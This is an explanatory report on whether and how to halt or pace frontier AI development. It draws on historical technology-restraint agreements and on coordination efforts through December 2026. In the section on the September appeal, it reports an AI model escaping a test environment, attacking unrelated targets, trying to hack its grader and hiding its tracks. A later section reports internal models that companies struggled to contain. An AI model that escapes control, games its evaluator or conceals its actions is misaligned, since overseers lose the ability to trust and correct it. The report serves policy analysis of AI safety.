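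| Starting risk from AI | Present people, 2.5% die each year | Present people, 0.75% die each year | Humanity's survival, 0.1% risk each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 16 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years | 29 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 20 years | 38 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 25 years | 42 years |

The last column assumes that a safe superintelligence would end every other threat to humanity's survival. On that assumption, the best time to launch is when the AI risk falls to about 1%, rather than to zero. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that people who selfishly value their own survival should accept even more risk.

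Carlsmith's own view is more cautious than the table implies. He favours a delay of at least a few years, and potentially quite a bit longer, if the world could start and stop a halt sensibly. He doubts that research would keep reducing the risk quickly for decades. Governments seldom give much weight to people who will live centuries from now, so Bostrom's narrower question may be closer to the one they would ask.

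The best halt may still be long even if research slows. With Bostrom's changing rates of progress and Carlsmith's 0.1% annual risk from other dangers, a civilisation facing a 20% AI risk should wait about 33 years. If other dangers threatened its survival at 1% a year, it should wait only 1.3 years. Carlsmith's biggest doubt about a long delay is that the world might become this much more dangerous in the meantime, for example because existing AI helped more people make biological weapons. He notes that this could also be a reason to halt earlier, before AI spreads such abilities.

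## What earlier agreements on dangerous technology show

Governments and scientists have agreed to limit dangerous technologies before, including some already in use around the world and others that had only been proposed. These cases help show whether substitutes make an agreement easier, what competitors turn to when an agreement restricts one option, and whether it is better to stop a technology early or late.

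### Replacing the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

In 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and stable chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The agreement came late, since two chemists had warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. By the time British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, factories were making about a million tonnes of CFCs a year.

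Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries at first agreed only to halve their production and use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they agreed to stop by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries got an extra ten years and a fund to help them pay for the change. Members also stopped trading CFCs with countries outside the agreement, and every country in the United Nations eventually joined.

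Each country reports its own production, but air samples provide an independent check. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the rise to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities cracked down. Scientists now expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040.

People still dispute whether substitutes for CFCs led to the treaty or resulted from it. In the usual account, DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, dropped its opposition to limits in 1986 because it realised it could sell more expensive replacements. The timing only partly supports this account. DuPont had scaled back its search for replacements around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and in 1986 it still expected them to take about five years. In early March 1988, six months after the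 treaty was signed, its chairman told American senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month, after a new scientific report on ozone loss, the company promised to stop making CFCs. The main replacement for refrigerators went into commercial production only around 1990.

The Montreal Protocol and the development of CFC substitutes probably helped each other. Chemists already knew which compounds might work as substitutes, so halving CFC production didn't look ruinous. The treaty then gave companies a reason to pay for factories and toxicity tests, and their progress made a full ban affordable. In 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that halving production within ten years would cost $3.55 per kilogram. By 1993, it put the cost of eliminating CFCs by 1996 at $2.45 per kilogram.

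A halt might encourage investment in tool AI in the same way. But a refrigerator with a new coolant keeps food just as cold, whereas tool AI leaves a person to take the actions. DuPont could also survive losing its CFC business, which brought in only about 2% of its revenue, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell little besides frontier AI.

The United States also had less to fear from other countries cheating than it would in an AI halt. The agency estimated in 1988 that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion over the long run and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion if the United States had acted alone, so it was never in a prisoner's dilemma. Tegmark hopes governments will see uncontrollable AI in the same way, but they have no comparable estimate for it.

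The substitutes had a flaw of their own. Many were powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 countries had to agree to cut those too.

### When competition moves to what is still allowed

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped a race to build battleships that the navies could barely afford. It limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each and Japan to 315,000, with smaller shares for France and Italy. The treaty had no inspectors, but a battleship is hard to hide in a shipyard, and the countries largely kept to these totals.

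The treaty also limited most other warships to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but it didn't limit their number. Navies treated the maximum as a target. By 1930, Japan had built or started 12 heavy cruisers of roughly this size, and Britain and Australia had built or started 15 between them. A conference in 1927 failed to agree on a limit. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12. Some countries cheated on size, which is harder to see than number. Italy's Zara-class cruisers, for example, were more than 1,000 tons over the limit. The United States and Japan each turned two unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers, the type of ship that would decide their war in the Pacific. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the earlier treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

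In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of their nuclear missile launchers. On land, this meant 1,054 for the Americans and about 1,600 for the Soviets. Each side could use satellites to count the other's silos, but not the warheads in each missile, and the agreement did not limit warheads.

By 1975, the United States had replaced 550 single-warhead missiles with missiles that carried three warheads each, for a total of 1,650, without building new silos. The Soviet Union put missiles that could carry ten warheads each into 308 of its silos, enough for 3,080 warheads. Both countries had earlier proposed banning multiple warheads, but each on terms that suited itself. The American proposal required inspections on Soviet soil, and the Soviet proposal allowed flight tests, which the United States had already done and the Soviet Union had not. Henry Kissinger,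 who had led the American side, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought more carefully about where multiple warheads would lead.

Whether this kind of shift matters depends on what competitors shift to. A cruiser was less powerful than the battleship it replaced in the budget. Multiple warheads were arguably more dangerous than extra launchers, because one missile could threaten several enemy missiles, which made striking first more tempting. A compute threshold could likewise push developers towards narrow medical tools, as its supporters want, or towards more efficient training methods, which is why Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. But negotiators in 1972 limited what they could count, and an AI agreement that did the same would not cover training methods.

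### Stopping before the danger is real

In 1974, soon after biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone some experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules graded by risk. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. The scientists agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments yet.

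The American government made these rules a condition of research grants in 1976. Local committees checked compliance, and companies followed the rules voluntarily. As experiments continued without harm, officials relaxed the rules from the late 1970s, and most of the work soon needed no special approval. The Asilomar limits therefore had a working way to end, unlike the treaties in Finke's survey. They also delayed useful products very little, since bacteria were making human insulin by 1978. Asilomar is good evidence that a temporary halt need not become permanent, but weaker evidence that rivals can agree to one, because the scientists wanted to continue under safe conditions and no large industry yet depended on the work.

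A later pause in biology also led to official rules. In 2012, influenza researchers stopped work on making bird flu more transmissible, and the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* traces later American policies on enhanced pathogens to that decision.

Countries agreed to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, when several armies had prototypes and a Chinese company had begun to market one. The ban forbids the use or transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently. It set up no inspections and did not ban the weapons' development, yet no army has adopted them widely. The ban required little sacrifice because soldiers had other ways to disable an enemy, and lasers for measuring distance or temporarily dazzling people remained legal.

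### The effort to prevent mirror life

The closest current parallel to an early AI halt is the effort to prevent mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life. Many of these molecules come in left-handed and right-handed versions, and living things generally use only one. A mirror bacterium would work like an ordinary one, but immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it. Most antibiotics would not work on it, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries argued that nobody should create such organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

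Scientists have been unusually willing to stop trying to create mirror life. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that some of those who issued the warning had worked towards it themselves. As recently as 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a project that aimed to build mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders supported related work. Several American funders now refuse to pay for attempts to create mirror life, and *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that no group is known to be trying.

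The existence of a substitute also makes it easier to forgo mirror bacteria. Their main use would be to manufacture mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs because the body does not easily break them down. WHO thinks that ordinary chemical methods could produce enough of these molecules. People would therefore give up very little by never building the bacteria, and even someone who thought the danger was exaggerated would have little reason to race to build them.

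Despite these advantages, the restraint is still mostly voluntary. A UNESCO committee recommended a global moratorium, but none was in place by February 2026. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, has convened an international group to recommend policies, and one of the group's four leaders heads an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*). An earlier Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025) suggested starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises, and later regulating the technologies that make mirror life possible. In November 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) still described policy discussions as emerging. Nobody has created mirror life, but scientists might be able to do so in 10 to 30 years.

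The hardest question is which earlier steps to forbid. The US National Academies held a workshop on how to govern the steps toward a self-sufficient mirror bacterium. Some scientists would draw the line at a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. Others want one because it would make mirror drugs easier to manufacture. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert whom Ireland interviewed, would rather nobody built one but could accept it if nobody then put it into a living or synthetic cell. AI negotiators face much the same problem in deciding whether to forbid a capable model that somebody could turn into an agent.

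Meanwhile, the earlier steps toward mirror life are getting easier. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers noted in March 2026 that laboratories had built enzymes that copy mirrored genetic material. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments must act before the first mirror organism exists, because there are few reliable warning signs and the first success might be impossible to contain. The paper recommends that the United States work with China on prevention and promise never to build mirror life, even if it suspects someone else of trying.

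Inspectors would currently struggle to detect mirror organisms. In November 2026, British researchers proposed the first known test, which would add fluorescent probes to a sample and measure which way the emitted light twists, but they had not yet tried it (Nield, 2026, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*). A response in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* (Issues in Science and Technology) argues that agreed stopping points suit legitimate researchers but do not address someone who wants to cause a catastrophe.

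The blog post *Mirror Life* relays a sceptical argument by Alexander Titus, who works on AI and biotechnology policy, that scientists from gene splicing onwards have repeatedly predicted disasters that never happened, while the benefits did arrive. This is a fair warning about overconfidence. But researchers did the early gene-splicing experiments under strict precautions, so the lack of accidents does not show that the precautions were unnecessary.

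### Control that came too late or had no checks

The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in June 1946, ten months after it used two atomic bombs. Under the plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mining to enrichment. The authority could inspect any country, and no government could veto punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

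The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. It was already working on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. The Baruch Plan would have left the Americans with a monopoly during the transition and the knowledge to rebuild afterwards, so the Soviets had reason to distrust even a sincere offer. A leading AI country would face the same suspicion if it proposed a halt while keeping its best models. Scher and colleagues' draft avoids one of the Baruch Plan's obstacles by giving both the United States and China a veto, but this weakens enforcement.

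The American plan also relied on "denatured" reactor fuel, which its drafters thought countries could use safely because it would be hard to turn into a bomb. They were too optimistic about plutonium. In 1962, the United States successfully tested a bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium. An agreement that permits a supposedly safe version of a technology can fail if engineers have misjudged how easily someone could convert it.

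The Biological Weapons Convention won Soviet support but had no inspections. The United States had already renounced biological weapons on its own in 1969, partly because they added little to its nuclear arsenal. The convention, which took effect in 1975, banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling them. Around then, the Soviet Union was expanding its biological weapons programme under the cover of a civilian drug organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

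Tens of thousands of people worked in the Soviet biological weapons programme, but about 15 years passed before someone with detailed knowledge of it reached the West. This suggests that whistleblowers may not expose a large secret AI project quickly. The Soviet case also suggests that a ban without checks can make things worse. Honest countries dismantled their programmes, while the Soviet Union continued its own and, according to later accounts by its scientists, assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

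### Technologies that nobody built

Famous treaties are a poor sample of how often people show restraint with dangerous technology. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people underestimate restraint because they remember new weapons and failed treaties but tend to forget abandoned projects, and often assume that the ones they do remember could never have worked. Maas has compiled a preliminary list of about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment.

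States have sometimes given up weapons, or declined to build them, despite serious military incentives. They have undertaken or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons that would have scattered "death dust". The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Mistaken beliefs about the law have sometimes slowed a technology too. Investors in England neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries, partly because they thought Parliament had banned them.

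Suppose historians know of 40 dangerous technologies that somebody built and ten that everybody abandoned, so restraint seems to succeed 20% of the time. If people abandoned another 30 without historians knowing, the true rate is 40 out of 80, or 50%. But if half of those 40 abandoned technologies would never have worked, people held back from only 20 of the 60 workable ones, or 33%.

Both corrections matter, but nobody knows how large they are. Maas acknowledges that it can be hard to tell why a project ended. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, raised safety fears but were also expensive. In the early 1990s, the American military research agency DARPA cancelled a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. That delayed one route to AI, but it shows little about whether a government would cancel a programme that was succeeding. The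 most useful cases are those in which a state gave up a technology it wanted and could have built. They show that restraint is possible under pressure, but there are too few of them to estimate how likely it is for AI.

### Where AI differs

The table compares frontier AI with technologies that people have tried to limit. The ratings are rough judgements of the situation when each attempt began.

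| Technology | Military value | Commercial value | Visibility to outsiders | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Low | High, but replaceable | High, through air samples | Slow |
| Battleships | High | None | High | Slow |
| Multiple warheads | High | None | Low | Moderate |
| Gene splicing | Uncertain | Low at first | Low | Fast |
| Blinding lasers | Low | None | Low | Slow |
| Biological weapons | Disputed | None, but the equipment has civilian uses | Low | Moderate |
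| Mirror life | Uncertain | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Frontier AI | High | Very high | High for large clusters, low for code and methods | Very fast |

None of the other technologies combined high military value with high commercial value. Battleships were not sold to the public, and armies did not need CFCs. AI developers can finance their next model by selling the current one, and the same model may interest a defence ministry. *Paths Untaken* notes that states found it easier to abandon technologies that took many uncertain steps to build and earned nothing along the way. It also helped when a single institution controlled the work or the public disliked it. In 2022, Maas thought these features were absent or weaker for AI. Public aversion to AI has grown since then, but so have the profits from it.

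Some parts of AI are easier to monitor than others. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of its capabilities are often imprecise. This applies more to models and methods than to large data centres, which are about as easy to find as missile silos. Inspectors eventually counted warheads as well as silos, by looking inside missiles under a 1991 treaty, two decades after the first limits. Finke thinks states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they considered nuclear war an unacceptable risk. If they came to fear AI as much, they might accept inspectors in data centres too.

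The speed of AI development is the hardest difference to overcome. The talks that produced the 1972 limits took two and a half years, and the United States began to deploy multiple warheads partway through. At its average growth rate since 2010, the training compute of notable AI models would rise about 38-fold during talks of the same length. The Montreal Protocol took 13 years from the first scientific warning to the signing, and negotiators could begin with a partial cut and tighten it as the evidence improved. They had that time because ozone loss was gradual and most of the damage was reversible. An AI agreement could also start small and grow stricter, but only if the first serious failure left people able to respond.

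## Attempts at coordination up to December 2026

Companies and governments have made mostly voluntary promises on AI. By early December 2026, no group of rivals had accepted a binding limit on how capable their systems may become. By contrast, governments began protecting the ozone layer with a partial but legally binding cut in the chemicals that damage it.

### Appeals before 2026

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. No leading company stopped, and Elon Musk, who had signed it, launched xAI a few months later.

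At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had kept to them. The October 2025 statement against superintelligence called for a prohibition with no end date, but did not specify how to define the ban or check compliance.

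### How the September appeal came about

In July 2026, an OpenAI research model escaped from a test environment, and a swarm of agents attacked Hugging Face. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) notes that they also organised themselves and hid their tracks. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

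In August, OpenAI said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. It released the model in September. Later that month, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). The resignation set off a surge of public and congressional anger.

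Amodei published his essay on 12 September, a few days after the resignation. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like July's but more capable could take over the entire internet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Other companies, including Anthropic, had had similar but less severe incidents, so he thought every leading developer should act as if the July incident had happened to it.

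### What Amodei changed his mind about

In January, Amodei had called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that if companies in democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. He did not see how anyone could convince them to stop, given AI's economic and military value and the lack of any way to enforce a promise.

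By September he thought slowing down was possible and necessary, but he still opposed a halt. He also thought the six-month pause proposed in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way. Studying them to solve today's problems would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. In his view, current models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong.

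His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
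3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the problem of verification seriously.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, and that coordinated pacing could provide it without sacrificing the American lead. The time American companies can gain by themselves depends on the size of that lead. If they are seven months ahead, the average gap in Epoch AI's index, and stop completely, Chinese companies will catch up in seven months. If they work at half speed instead, catching up will take 14 months, but American progress will still be delayed by only seven. Chinese companies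 would probably slow down somewhat too, because they would have fewer new models to copy. Even so, gaining one or two years would probably require China's cooperation or much tighter limits on its chips.

Amodei wants both stricter chip controls and a slowdown. It may be hard to get both, because stricter controls would strengthen Chinese suspicions that a slowdown is meant to contain China.

### The ladder of agreements

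Amodei also ranked four agreements that rival governments might reach, from most to least feasible. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes all four. The table adds what each government would need to check.

| Agreement | What governments would do | What they would need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow, dangerous uses | Forbid uses such as making biological weapons | Whether anyone has used AI in this way |
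| Shared testing | Test models for cyber and biological risks before release, perhaps through a global standards body | The finished models |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Limit how fast AI can develop better versions of itself | How companies use AI in their own research |
| Full pacing or a pause | Substantially limit the overall rate of AI development | Chips, training runs and research methods |

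Shared testing would not address some of the danger that prompted the essay. The July incident involved a research model, so a rule that required testing only before a model's release might not have prevented it.

Amodei argues that governments would give up relatively little strategic advantage by moving from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" under a speed limit. He compares it to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each country its deterrent. Compliance with a speed limit would be harder to verify, however, because satellites could count missile silos but cannot show which model designed an experiment. A partial halt based on compute might therefore be easier to check, even though governments would have to give up more.

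### How rivals and critics responded

Musk wrote "Dario is right" on the day the essay appeared. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres. Sam Altman also agreed, writing, "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." He said OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. He expected progress to remain rapid but slower than it could be, since monitoring and making the case that a model is safe take significant resources.

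Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies in one country would set the rules for everyone. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate economic power in Anthropic. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said that until companies settle and publish the details, independent audits remain voluntary and under the companies' control.

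Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, thought a slowdown was possible in theory but "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. She suggested that governments could make AI companies more responsible for the risks they create, or limit data centres' access to electricity and water. A single government could take either step without a treaty, but it would slow only its own companies.

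### Whether companies may legally agree to slow down

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. If two carmakers agreed to delay a better engine, their customers would lose the benefits of competition. A deal among AI companies to hold back stronger models could look similar to a court, even if they made it for safety reasons.

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one before working on safety, and Gomez opposed the idea. On 18 September, six days after the essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

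The law generally lets companies behave alike if each makes its own decision, so Anthropic takes little legal risk by slowing down without asking anything of its rivals. The risk is greater if each company holds back because the others have promised to do the same, but a company in an assurance game needs that promise.

A law could solve the antitrust problem by setting the limit directly, since companies would then be obeying the government rather than a private agreement. Guidance from regulators might also help. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

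### The White House accord

President Trump resisted the calls for a slowdown. His administration has long favoured light regulation, partly to stay ahead of China, and he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. On 29 September, however, he brought together OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and board oversight.

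Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), but it mentions possible future laws or regulations. Amodei described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled because the companies were accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

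The accord extended part of Amodei's first step to companies that had not volunteered for it, but it did not address the pace of development.

### What the United States and China agreed

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met three times in 2026 before December. After their three-day summit in Washington in September, the two governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

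Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's network without instructions, the American government could tell China that nobody had ordered an attack. But it would first have to learn about the incident from the company responsible for the agents, and China would have to believe the explanation. The channel also would not make such an incident less likely.

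Accounts of the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ but are compatible, because they draw on different remarks by Trump. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on guardrails, while Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) emphasises Trump's opposition to regulation. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day, he said he opposed, and would not allow, strong regulations that would control and suppress the technology.

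The official Chinese account, from the state news agency Xinhua, does not mention guardrails. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI in general.

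The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Xinhua's account does not include this. Such an agreement would extend the November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Joe Biden that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both concern how armies use AI, and neither limits how powerful AI may become.

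The evidence suggests that Trump and Xi agreed on the aim of human control but not on rules to achieve it. They also kept competing. Three days before the meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in other countries. Bessent said afterwards that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. The presidents expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

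### Declarations, bills and state laws

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

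On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). AI may change considerably in that year, which is little time to negotiate a treaty.

In the United States, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would ban superintelligence. Some states already have binding laws, but these are much milder. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York will require similar frameworks from January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

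### What developers did after the appeal

The leading companies kept releasing stronger products. On the day of the White House accord, OpenAI presented tools designed to make AI more persistent and independent, including a new personal assistant. On 9 November, Anthropic announced two versions of a new frontier model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The company also kept a stronger model unreleased.

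On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed anyone could safely release the companies' strongest internal models. In internal tests, both companies had struggled to contain or control models far more powerful than their public ones. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others thought training should stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

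That last point matters for any agreement because a company that stops releasing models but uses them for its own research may look restrained to customers while it continues to advance. Rivals would also find it harder to tell how far ahead it was.

On 30 November, Amodei proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require companies to assess risks, accept tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators. It would also set a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement and provide for pacing the frontier. States could pass stricter laws, and companies that complied could still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

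Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators when it announced two further steps. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days between models.

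The mathematician Olle Häggström was almost speechless at how short the 14-day wait was. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that AI needs six more generations to reach an extreme level of capability once self-improvement takes off. At most, the waiting periods would then add up as follows:

| Wait after each model | Total delay over six generations |
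|---|---|
| 14 days | 12 weeks |
| 60 days | About 12 months |
| 90 days | About 18 months |

The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. The proposed law might still provide close to the extra year that Amodei wants, but Anthropic's voluntary version would not. Both would provide more time if self-improvement needed more generations.

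### How far each step goes

The table compares the main steps with what a working halt would need.

| Step | Legally binding | Outsiders can check it | Includes the US and China | Limits capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | Yes, New York's from January 2027 | Partly | No | No |
| White House accord | No | Partly, through audits | US companies only | No |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No | Partly, through evaluators | No | Slows it slightly |
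| US–China incident channel | No | Only by the two governments | Yes | No |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | No | No | Yes, in Bessent's account | No |
| Paris Call | No | Partly, through outside tests | No | No |
| UN call for a framework | No | Not yet | Would involve both | Undecided |
| Sanders bill | Only if it becomes law | Unclear | US only | Yes |

The United States and China have agreed only on steps that do not limit AI capabilities. The steps that would limit them apply to only one company or one country, and the stronger of these is still a proposed law.

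### The start of an agreement, or the same race

Optimists can point out that these steps build on one another. Anthropic promised in September to admit evaluators and was working with them by the end of November, and the White House accord recommended something similar for Anthropic's rivals. Evaluators already inside a company could later check whether it was keeping to a speed limit, so admitting them, the least demanding part of the plan, makes the harder parts more practical. The incident channel could give American and Chinese officials experience sharing sensitive information before they negotiate over anything more valuable.

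Critics doubt that the companies want this to lead to anything that would hurt their business. After the September essay, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for an end to sales of the most advanced chips to China and for the government to be able to block unsafe models. Such rules could protect Anthropic from competitors. Self-interest explains the speed limit less well, because the limit applies to models that advance the frontier and so would hurt the leader most. But investors do not seem to expect a large cost so far. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the 14-day wait and the training delay.

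Others accept that Amodei is sincere but think the race will continue much as before. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects to Amodei's "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good safety practices and its rivals copy them. He argues that the company has to keep racing towards superintelligence to stay in the lead, which encourages its rivals to race too. He also argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that even the best of these practices are still far from adequate.

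Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project said the November essay was a step in the right direction but did not go far enough. He thinks making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

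Amodei rejects this. In the November essay he still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that developers could not build AI safely. The disagreement is partly about China and partly about how hard the safety problem is. The law he proposes could make a real difference if a year or two of research would be enough to solve that problem, but if it takes decades, pacing would delay the danger without giving researchers enough time to remove it.

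So far, the public evidence fits the critics' view better. METR found in October that progress was speeding up, and no company other than Anthropic is known to have adopted the 14-day wait. But most of these measures are only weeks old, and Anthropic's next pretraining run is not due to start until January.
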